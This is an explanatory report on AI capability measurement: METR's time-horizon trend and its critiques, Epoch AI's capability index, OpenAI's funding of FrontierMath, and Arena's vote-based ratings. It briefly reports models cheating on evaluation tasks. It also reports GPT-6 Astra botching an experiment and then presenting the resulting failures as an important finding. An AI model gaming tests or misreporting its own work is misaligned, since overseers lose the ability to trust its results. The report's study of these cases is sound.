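| 1,024 minutes (17 hours) | −1.8 | 14% |

The 50% horizon is 128 minutes, and the 80% horizon is about 26 minutes, a fifth as long.

The last step is to plot the horizons of leading models against their release dates, with a logarithmic vertical axis, and fit a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time. If the line rises from 128 to 512 minutes in a year, the horizon has doubled twice, so the doubling time is six months. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, release dates aren't used to calculate the horizons, so the method doesn't build in the exponential growth.

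The 80% horizon comes from the same curve as the 50% horizon, so it isn't a separate measurement. In a note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) explains that better results on hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon, because a curve with two parameters can't adjust each end independently. If the model above had a successor with α = 3.2 and β = 0.4, its 50% horizon would double to 256 minutes while its 80% horizon would fall from 26 minutes to 23. Nguyen and Fithian found that giving every model the same β predicted unseen results better on 11 of the 12 measures they tried. With a shared β, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so it adds no information.

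### Longer tasks and a steeper line

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., March 2025) introduced the method. It used 170 tasks and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour.

Most of those tasks took people eight hours or less, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) gives this as the reason for building a larger set. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, in many cases because the instructions were confusing or a model could easily cheat.

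| | March 2025 version | Time Horizon 1.1 (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Long tasks that METR timed people on | 6 | 5 |
| Doubling time, models since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time, models since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The doubling time fell by about a fifth, mainly because METR had changed the tasks. The time horizon of one version of GPT-4 dropped from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while that of the later GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, and changes like these made the trend line steeper. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty, but considered the larger set an improvement overall.

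The software that runs the tests also affects the results, though less. METR moved to a different testing system for version 1.1 and reran some models on the old tasks to check the effect. OpenAI's o3 scored 94 minutes on the old system and 78 on the new one. On the new tasks, its scores on the two systems were close, at 116 and 119 minutes.

### A measurement at its ceiling

The larger task set was soon too easy. In March 2026 METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and estimated its horizon at at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR added the result to the chart in May and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

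To locate a model's 50% point, METR needs many tasks that the model fails about half the time. Version 1.1 had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and for 26 of them METR relied on estimates of how long a person would take. When a model solves most of the available tasks, its 50% point depends on a handful of failures and on the assumed shape of the curve.

The top of the Mythos interval is 6.5 times the bottom, a difference of 2.7 doublings. At the latest doubling time of 3.6 months, that is nearly ten months of progress. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6, released earlier in 2026, was even wider. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) lists it as 5.3 to 66 hours, with an estimate of about 12 hours. The whole Mythos interval fits inside that range, so these estimates alone can't establish that Mythos was the more capable model.

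Small choices in the analysis also matter more near the ceiling. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its use of regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme values when fitting a curve. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones (METR, 2026).

METR was open about the problem and published a lower bound with a warning beside it. The chart still lacked time horizons for some recent models when interest in it was high, and METR's page listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among them. METR tells readers not to treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable models.

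### The November 2026 update

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used longer and harder tasks to measure longer time horizons. The best public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on tasks with checkable answers. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year.

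That doubling time isn't clear evidence of a further acceleration. It lies between two figures from version 1.1 that differ only in their starting date: 4.3 months for models since 2023 and 2.9 months for models since 2024. Growth from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 also implies a doubling about every 4.2 months. The new tasks may explain some of the difference, and a trend line fitted to many models need not match a comparison of two.

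Growth showed no sign of slowing by November 2026 either. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay about version 1.1, had already put it at about tenfold a year. The essay predicted that a slower pace would return in 2026 or 2027, once companies were spending much of their computing power on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from automatic rewards.

The change of tasks makes forecasts harder to grade. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 and a 20% chance of more than 40. By March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she thought this was much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original guess. But she made the forecast when METR was using the old tasks, which can't measure a horizon that long, and nobody knows what the same models would have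 scored on a longer version of those tasks.

METR also tested models on tasks that software can't grade. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and considered none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But on METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested.

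This is probably partly because of how companies train models. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as it can in coding, mathematics and the tasks behind the main chart. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed the more open-ended tests and was not surprised by the results. Kinniment and colleagues also found models improving on hard-to-score tasks, but these results depend more on METR's judgement, since its staff decided what counted as a useful evaluation.

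### Unrealistic tasks and unfamiliar workers

The tasks in the main chart are much tidier than most jobs. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists five differences that METR itself had acknowledged:

- Software can mark every answer, which limits how open-ended a task can be.
- The model doesn't have to cooperate or compete with anyone.
- Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource.
- A single mistake is rarely costly.
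- The surroundings seldom change unless the model changes them.

In the original paper METR also scored tasks for "messiness", using 16 factors that make real work harder. No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. The 30% figure is now out of date, since it comes from models of early 2025, but METR still says on its page that agents do worse on messier tasks. It adds that they do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when it is marked automatically. METR also found similar exponential growth in other fields, though the horizons differed widely.

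Contamination could also have raised some scores and not others. METR took most of its longer tasks from a bigger collection called HCAST, and the original paper used 46 of HCAST's task families. Witkin identified 35 of them. Eleven of those 35 had solutions on the public internet, and the tasks in ten more were public.

Witkin mainly criticizes METR's human completion times. METR found its engineers mostly through its staff's professional contacts and paid them $50–100 an hour, so slower work earned more. It offered bonuses for success and speed, but the speed bonus went only to the fastest person on each task. The engineers were also new to the material. In one comparison, METR's staff fixed problems in their own code 5 to 18 times faster than the hired engineers did.

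METR agrees that its task times are probably too long for an expert who knows the project. It recommends reading a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. A company therefore can't treat a 27-hour horizon as 27 hours of work by its experienced engineers.

People use the chart both to estimate how much staff time AI can replace and to judge how fast AI is improving. Witkin's conclusion that the chart cannot be fixed would follow if the first were its only use. For judging the rate of improvement, the size of an error matters less than whether it changes with task length.

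### How far errors move a forecast

METR's confidence intervals treat each task's human completion time as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis without that assumption, using code written almost entirely by AI.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on horizons |
|---|---|
| Include uncertainty in the human times | Confidence intervals widen by 14% |
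| Take account of people's failed attempts | Horizons rise by 28–47% |
| Assume a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people | Horizons move 2.3-fold in either direction |

The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. This makes sense, because multiplying all the human times by the same number raises or lowers the whole line on a logarithmic chart without tilting it. The effect on a forecast date is simple to calculate:

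**shift in months = doubling time × log₂(size of the error)**

A 2.3-fold error is 1.2 doublings, which at 3.6 months per doubling shifts the date of each milestone by about four months if the trend holds. Milestones come later than the chart implies if METR's human times are too long, and earlier if they are too short. The same calculation gives a shift of 8 to 15 months for the 5-to-18-fold gap between METR's staff and its hired engineers, assuming the gap is the same at every task length.

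An error in the doubling time matters more the further ahead the forecast goes. For the time horizon to grow from 27 hours to 2,000, about a working year, takes 6.2 doublings, or 22 months. If the doubling time were 10% longer, it would take two more months.

Errors that vary with task length could distort the measured doubling time more. If METR is right about ten-minute tasks but a suitable expert would take two and a half hours on its ten-hour tasks, then a model whose time horizon appears to grow from ten minutes to ten hours has made 3.9 doublings, not 5.9. A measured doubling time of 3.6 months should then be 5.4 months. Witkin suspects an error in this direction, because expertise probably saves more time on long tasks than on short ones.

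ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people. If so, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test this.

Human time is also an imperfect guide to how hard a task is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. This casts some doubt on the rapid growth after GPT-4, whose horizon was about four minutes. It matters less for today's models, whose horizons are far longer than 30 minutes.

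Whether the trend will hold is a bigger uncertainty than any of these. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth curves to the version 1.1 data and finds that they fit equally well but give very different forecasts. METR defends its straight line by arguing that exponential growth fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than linear or hyperbolic growth, and that nothing since has suggested a slowdown. Those are good reasons to call past growth exponential, but weaker reasons to expect it to continue for several more years.

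Outsiders could do all this work because METR publishes its data and code. Their reanalyses are only partly independent, since they all use METR's tasks and human completion times. Agreement among them supports METR's calculations, but to test the measurements themselves, a second organization would have to write new tasks and time different people.

### The 50% threshold

Critics often ask for a stricter threshold than 50%, because a worker who fails half the time isn't much use for most jobs. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could ruin the result. It expects the trend to look similar at higher reliability because the 50% and 80% trends are similar. That similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, since both numbers come from the same curve.

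The choice of curve shows why METR is cautious. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents? (2025)* notes the large gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. Its title refers to another way of describing that gap: if every extra minute of a task carries the same risk of failure, success decays with a half-life, as radioactive material does. For the model in the earlier example, with a horizon of 128 minutes, the two curves give these results:

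| Success rate | Logistic curve | Half-life curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 128 minutes | 128 minutes |
| 80% | 26 minutes | 41 minutes |
| 99% | 38 seconds | 1.9 minutes |

The curves are built to agree at 50%, but they differ threefold at 99%. At present, a 99% figure would mostly reflect the choice of curve, though readers who care about reliability are right to want one.

On tasks near GPT-5's 50% time horizon of about two and a quarter hours, METR found that the model always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% success rate is therefore an average across tasks, not the chance of success on every attempt. Trying again helps only on tasks with mixed results. A company that can tell which group a task belongs to will get more from the model than it would expect from the 50% figure.

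The opposite complaint is that a fixed threshold understates progress. People also fail more often on longer tasks, so a model that completes half of all week-long tasks might already be as reliable as the people METR hires. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* therefore compares models with people's own success rates. The figure in the title is more than 800,000 years, far longer than any test could check. The essay more modestly estimates that AI would match people on METR's software tasks in early 2026, or in late 2026 against a stronger human comparison group. METR's fixed threshold is less informative about when AI overtakes people, but it gives horizons short enough to check against the tasks.

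### Naam's comparison with work inside companies

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, he puts METR-style horizons at 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A second comparison gives a leading model an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

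Both sides of the comparison are horizons at 80% success, but METR didn't measure the larger numbers. Naam used figures reconstructed from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so they depend on the assumption that index scores translate reliably into METR horizons. They also use the 80% threshold, where *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* puts METR's own figures off by an order of magnitude.

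The tasks also differ, because METR chooses self-contained ones with clear instructions, whereas the internal figures cover whatever the companies' staff were working on. Company staff know their own code, so if the internal figures count the hours they would need, the same work will look shorter than on METR's scale. The 5-to-18-fold gap that METR found between its staff and its hired engineers could then explain much of a 33-fold difference.

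Some real requests are also impossible or too vague for anyone to complete, as Naam's critics have objected. Such requests have a surprisingly large effect on the 80% horizon. Suppose 15% of requests of every length are impossible. To succeed on 80% of all requests, a model then has to complete 94% of the possible ones. For the example model, that cuts the 80% horizon from 26 minutes to about 5, though the model is no less capable.

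These differences could plausibly produce a gap of this size even if METR's measurements were perfect. Naam's figures are better evidence against the common misreading that an AI with a one-day horizon can do a day's office work. METR warns against this misreading too, and Naam credits it with trying to close the gap.

Naam's claim about growth is harder to explain away. He reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict. A constant difference in how people time tasks would not slow the growth. A change in the work might, because employees tend to give better models harder jobs, but that would need checking. The 33-fold ratio compares the same models on both sides, while the 133-fold ratio uses whatever model was at the frontier in September, so the increase is not itself evidence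 of a widening gap.

The internal numbers also come from the companies being measured, which choose what to record and release. For a fair comparison, an outside group could draw a random sample of a company's internal tasks, time both METR's contractors and the company's engineers on them, and judge people and models by the same standard of success. Repeating this with the same tasks would show whether the internal horizon is really growing more slowly.

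## Epoch AI's capability index and the funding of FrontierMath

METR's chart depends on one set of tasks, which becomes too easy as models improve. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks, so harder ones can still measure progress when older ones saturate. One of those benchmarks is FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI produced for OpenAI with OpenAI's funding. The public learned of this funding only around the time OpenAI announced a record score on the benchmark.

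### How the index joins benchmarks

Most models have taken only some of the existing benchmarks, and 40% on one may be more impressive than 90% on another. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the index. It gives each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and predicts a score from the three:

**score = σ(α × (C − D))**

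The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−x</sup>), turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A steep slope means the questions are about equally hard, so scores climb quickly from near zero to near 100% as models improve.

METR's curve has the same shape, but METR judges difficulty by how long a task takes people. Epoch infers it from the scores alone, counting a benchmark as hard if capable models do badly on it and a model as capable if it does well on hard benchmarks. These definitions depend on each other, so a computer solves for every difficulty and capability at once, which is possible if enough models have been tested on several of the same benchmarks.

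Suppose three models have these scores on two benchmarks:

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 50% | 1.8% |
| Model 2 | 88% | 50% |
| Model 3 | Not tested | 88% |

The first step is to convert the scores to log-odds, ln(score ÷ (1 − score)), which undoes the logistic function and leaves α × (C − D). A score of 1.8% becomes −4, 50% becomes 0 and 88% becomes 2.

1. Set the easy benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1, as a convention. Model 1 then has a capability of 0 and Model 2 a capability of 2.
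2. Model 2 scored 50% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is also 2. Model 1 is 2 units below this and has log-odds of −4, so the slope is 2.
3. Model 3 has log-odds of 2 on the hard benchmark. With a slope of 2, it must be 1 unit above the difficulty, which gives it a capability of 3.

The formula also predicts that Model 3 would score about 95% on the easy benchmark, which it never took. Model 3's rating depends on the other models' results too. If Model 2 had scored 40% on the hard benchmark, that benchmark would look harder, and Model 3's estimated capability would rise to about 3.3 without a new test.

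The real calculation is less fragile because it has far more scores than unknowns. Ho and his co-authors used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations, and left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. They fit the values by minimizing the squared prediction errors, with a penalty on extreme values. Epoch ran some of the tests itself under consistent conditions and took other scores from outside sources, where conditions often varied from model to model.

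A model's score on the index can still change after it is published. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. By 23 October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) had Fable 5.1 at 166 too. Epoch updates its data continuously, so the change most likely came from new or revised test results. An index score is therefore best quoted with its date.

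Google DeepMind funded the *Rosetta Stone* research, and two of the paper's five authors worked at the company. The same formula applies to every company's models, and Epoch published the code, so anyone can rerun the calculation. A sponsor that wanted to favor its own models could do so more easily by influencing the choice of benchmarks.

### What a point on the index means

The scale's zero and unit are both arbitrary. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense language understanding, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. The published index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. That does not make GPT-5 15% more capable, because the zero is arbitrary.

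Differences between models' scores are more meaningful than the scores themselves. The 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 corresponds to roughly 0.7–0.8 units on the original scale, depending on which version of Sonnet is used. A two-point lead would therefore add at most about two percentage points to a model's score on a benchmark with WinoGrande's slope.

However, equal steps need not be equal gains in ability. Ho and his co-authors found that capability scores predict METR's time horizons fairly well, and published a formula for converting one to the other. By that formula, the 1.05-unit step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raises the horizon from about 4 minutes to 3 hours. A second step of the same size would multiply the horizon by the same ratio, to about 145 hours, adding more than three working weeks.

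A single number also can't show what a model is good at. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images and where Google's Gemini models did better than predicted. Epoch has since calculated separate indices for some subjects, and Lee gives Astra 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 has 167. Which model leads overall therefore depends partly on how many benchmarks of each kind Epoch includes. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence. Ho and colleagues think their selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, using its own choice of benchmarks.

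Combining benchmarks doesn't fully solve saturation. As older benchmarks saturate, the index scores of the strongest models depend more on newer, harder tests. Few models have done well on those tests, so the method tends to overestimate how difficult they are.

### Testing for an acceleration

Researchers can use a long, continuous series of scores to check whether AI progress is speeding up. Ho and colleagues first tested their method for doing this on simulated data. When they doubled the rate of improvement partway through, the method usually detected the change within two or three months. But it also reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% in some conditions, when the rate was constant.

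If one period in five contained a real acceleration and the method caught every one, 100 periods would produce 20 correct alarms and about 30 false ones. The researchers recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate. In the real data, they found a break in April 2024, when annual progress rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units, just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a better test, fitting eight kinds of curve to early data and checking how well each predicted later results, mainly over the following six months. It applied the test to the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

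On the first three measures, they found strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines fitted the data best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line fitted best, but the data covered only about a year before reasoning models appeared.

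The three positive results aren't fully independent. FrontierMath scores went into both the ECI and the mathematics index, and all three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, the fields best suited to reinforcement learning. Progress in other fields may not have sped up as much.

Several other accelerating curves fitted nearly as well as the two straight lines. The choice affects forecasts, because the two lines imply that progress changed pace once and then kept to the new pace, while some of the other curves keep getting steeper. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, wrote in October that the index was still rising as before, which is consistent with either pattern.

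### Equal on the index, unequal at work

Epoch has also tested models on its staff's work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. It graded the results against the standards it applies to employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

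A model that scores 65% may have met only the easy requirements, so the score doesn't mean that it can do 65% of the job. Epoch would have rejected or revised all of these pieces of work if an employee had submitted them. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

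*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. None of the six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the employee standard on any task. Those two were roughly tied on the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more.

A gap that large is a reason not to choose a model by its index score, but the comparison is small. In October there were 11 equally weighted tasks, so going from complete failure to complete success on two of them would raise an average by 18 points. Human graders also have to decide whether a chart is clear or a research idea is useful, and here they were judging how well AI could do their colleagues' jobs.

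The choice of tasks also affects the headline result. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models master, "no model passes any task" will remain true however much the models improve. Epoch could show that improvement by reporting the number of retired tasks beside the average.

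### OpenAI's commission

FrontierMath began as an attempt to write problems that the best models could not yet solve. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, the investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot, and Epoch approached several potential funders before reaching an agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and provided technical expertise as well as money.

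Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI. Its contract required OpenAI's permission to mention the company publicly. Epoch had asked for permission before the announcement, but OpenAI agreed only shortly before unveiling its o3 model on 20 December. Epoch then acknowledged OpenAI's support in a new version of its paper, but didn't explain who owned the problems or who could see the solutions.

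Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know about OpenAI's role. They had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and most believed that only Epoch would use their work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. In January 2025 a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew wide attention to the arrangement. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that the inconsistent communication had been a mistake and that Epoch should have insisted on being open with its contributors.

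Besiroglu said the contract had limited what Epoch AI could say. But Epoch later said it had been free to tell the contributing mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring the work. OpenAI therefore shares responsibility for the delay in telling the public, while Epoch alone was responsible for not telling the mathematicians.

Epoch then set out the terms, under which OpenAI owns all 300 problems and can see the solutions to 250 of them. OpenAI gets only the questions for the other 50, which form a hold-out set. Epoch can test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share questions or answers with anyone else.

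The hold-out set also caused confusion. Besiroglu's reply gave the impression that it already existed, but Elliot Glazer, who led the project, said that Epoch was still developing it. So Epoch had no finished set of problems to check o3's record with when OpenAI announced it. The economist Paul Romer called the messaging "muddled" (Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*) and predicted that OpenAI would not allow an independent assessment of o3.

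### What remained a suspicion

Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained a model on FrontierMath. OpenAI had verbally agreed with Epoch not to, and said it had not used the data to guide the development of o1 or o3. It also had little time to do so, because mathematicians were still writing problems that autumn.

The suspicion was still reasonable, since outsiders couldn't check either assurance. As Epoch described it, the verbal agreement covered only training, but a company can benefit from a benchmark without training on it, for example by using it to choose between versions of a model or to decide which mathematical skills need work.

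Epoch did test o3 after its public release in April 2025, and got about 10%, compared with the more than 25% that OpenAI announced in December. There are possible innocent explanations for the difference. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reports that OpenAI had also published a lower figure in December, which matched Epoch's. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used better supporting software, more computing power, or a different set of problems (180 instead of 290). The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before its release, said that the public version was a different model. Romer's prediction was therefore wrong about o3 as a product, but Epoch's test did not independently confirm the December record.

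Once finished, the 50-problem hold-out set could reveal a large advantage from having the answers to the other 250 problems, but not a small one. A model trained on those answers should score higher on the 250 than on the 50. But even if a model's true success rate were 50% on both groups, its two scores could easily differ by as much as 15 percentage points by chance, so a smaller gap would prove little. OpenAI also has the hold-out questions and could pay mathematicians to solve them, though nothing suggests that it has.

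### Wrong answers and a saturated top tier

FrontierMath's biggest proven fault was errors in its answers. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch released a corrected version the next month, and its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the final share of problems found to have errors as 42%.

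| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 (hardest) |
|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Remaining | 295 | 43 |

In Tier 4, 19 of the 50 original problems had errors. If every error had made the official answer wrong, a mathematician who solved every problem correctly would have scored only 62%. The errors also affected the ECI, because the scores Epoch used in December 2025 predated the correction. Keeping the problems secret protected the benchmark from contamination, but it also kept most mathematicians from noticing the errors.

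In September 2026, OpenAI announced that *GPT-6 Astra* had scored 98% on the corrected Tier 4, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch keeps private, out of 43 in total. Astra solved the last problem that no AI had solved before, and Epoch declared the tier saturated three months after its correction (量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026)).

OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of FrontierMath, so some readers will doubt that its model deserved the record. Unsolved problems offer a way to check, since no company can have seen the answers. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AIs 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 for each. Astra settled two, and the other AIs settled none. Two successes are too few for a firm ranking, but they suggest that Astra's strength in mathematics doesn't depend on access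 to Epoch's solutions.

### Who pays Epoch now

In October 2026 Coefficient Giving, Epoch's main donor, gave it $22,732,096, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. This is almost half of what Coefficient has given Epoch since 2022. Coefficient gave smaller sums earlier that year, including $2.74 million for tracking data centers and $600,000 for computing power.

Epoch also works for the companies whose models it ranks. In 2026 it audited FrontierMath's data for OpenAI, which owns the problems and probably paid for at least some of the checking. It also tested an "AI co-mathematician" on FrontierMath for Google DeepMind. Epoch evaluated models for DeepMind and xAI in 2025 and did a small benchmark pilot for Anthropic in 2024.

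Several of Epoch's donors have had financial ties to AI companies. Coefficient, formerly Open Philanthropy, has received most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. When Anthropic announced its first major funding round in May 2021, it named Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as the lead investor, and Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt as participants. Tallinn has donated $600,000 to Epoch and is the main backer of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has given $646,000. Schmidt's foundation, Schmidt Sciences, funded a pilot for one of the newer FrontierMath benchmarks. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who gave $200,000 for another benchmark pilot, used to work at OpenAI and runs a fund that invests in AI.

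An investment made in 2021 doesn't show what a donor owns today, and a donor with shares in Anthropic has much less control over a benchmark than a company that owns the benchmark's questions. But philanthropic donors can still have financial ties to the AI industry, and Epoch's funding page doesn't mention these ties.

### Which remedies would help

Epoch has promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly without being asked. Its FrontierMath pages now mention OpenAI's funding and exclusive access. To keep the promise, Epoch will have to turn down any contract that, like OpenAI's, lets a sponsor delay disclosure. It could also publish how much companies pay it. Its funding page gives amounts for most donations but not for company work, and may omit jobs worth less than $30,000, so readers can't calculate what share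 of Epoch's income comes from AI companies.

More donors would make Epoch less vulnerable to losing any one of them. At present, Coefficient could force it to shrink drastically by cutting its funding. Taking money from several rival companies would reduce the incentive to favor one over another, but the companies also share interests, such as having benchmarks that make AI progress look impressive.

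A hold-out set works better if the evaluator owns it and the sponsor sees neither the questions nor the answers. It also has to be large enough to detect a modest advantage, which is expensive when each problem takes an expert many hours to write. Someone outside Epoch should also check the answers. Epoch began reviewing other organizations' benchmarks in October 2026, and in one batch of eight it verified one, found three flawed and lacked enough information to judge four. FrontierMath's own record is a good reason for another group to review Epoch's benchmarks too.

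Equal access would remove OpenAI's advantage, but Epoch can't offer it for the original problems without OpenAI's permission. Selling every company the answers would also make contamination worse. It would be better to give no developer the private problems and charge them all the same price for a test, with a discount for academic groups and small companies that couldn't otherwise afford one.

Epoch AI can give developers more access to a benchmark when its problems are unsolved. Epoch's *About FrontierMath* explains that the Open Problems benchmark includes only questions whose solutions a computer can check. Epoch's work for OpenAI in 2026 included the verifier, the software that does the checking. A company could train a model against a verifier until the model found a solution, but the result would still be new mathematics. However, comparing that model with one whose developer had no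 verifier would be unfair, so Epoch should offer the software to every developer at the same price and publish the terms.

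## Arena's public-vote leaderboard

Arena is a website that ranks AI models by public vote. Unlike the benchmarks behind the ECI, it has no fixed questions or correct answers. A visitor types any request, two unnamed models answer side by side, and the visitor votes for the better answer or calls a tie. Arena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and later became a company, first called LMArena and now Arena. The paper *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) described the method when the site had about 240,000 votes. By February 2026 it had more than five million, according to Arena.

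People rely heavily on Arena's rankings, though they are essentially an opinion poll. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) wrote that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by them. Some betting markets now use the rankings to determine payouts.

### From votes to ratings

Arena first used Elo, the rating system from chess, which adjusts two players' ratings after each game. Elo suits players whose strength changes over time, but a model normally stays the same after release. In December 2023 the organizers, a research group called LMSYS, therefore switched to the Bradley-Terry model, as they announced in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023). This method considers all the votes together and finds the ratings that best explain them. If models A and B have ratings *R*<sub>A</sub> and *R*<sub>B</sub>, then:

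**chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10<sup>(R<sub>B</sub> − R<sub>A</sub>) ÷ 400</sup>)**

For a 25-point lead, the exponent is −25 ÷ 400, or −0.0625. Ten to that power is 0.866, and 1 ÷ 1.866 is 0.536, so the leader should win about 54% of comparisons. With a 100-point lead, it should win about 64%.

The formula also gives expected results for models that voters have never compared directly. If A is 100 points above B and B is 100 points above C, A should beat C 76% of the time. This assumes that strength is a single quantity, so the prediction can be wrong if A is good at code and C at poetry.

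Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, gives the rating of each company's best model in March 2026. The formula turns them into expected results against the leader:

| Company | Rating | Leader's expected share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,503 | – |
| xAI | 1,495 | 51% |
| Google | 1,494 | 51% |
| OpenAI | 1,481 | 53% |
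| Alibaba | 1,449 | 58% |
| DeepSeek | 1,424 | 61% |
| Meta | 1,335 | 72% |

The top four companies' models are within 22 points of each other. Someone who switched from the fourth company's model to the first's would prefer the new model's answer 53 times in 100, a difference many people wouldn't notice.

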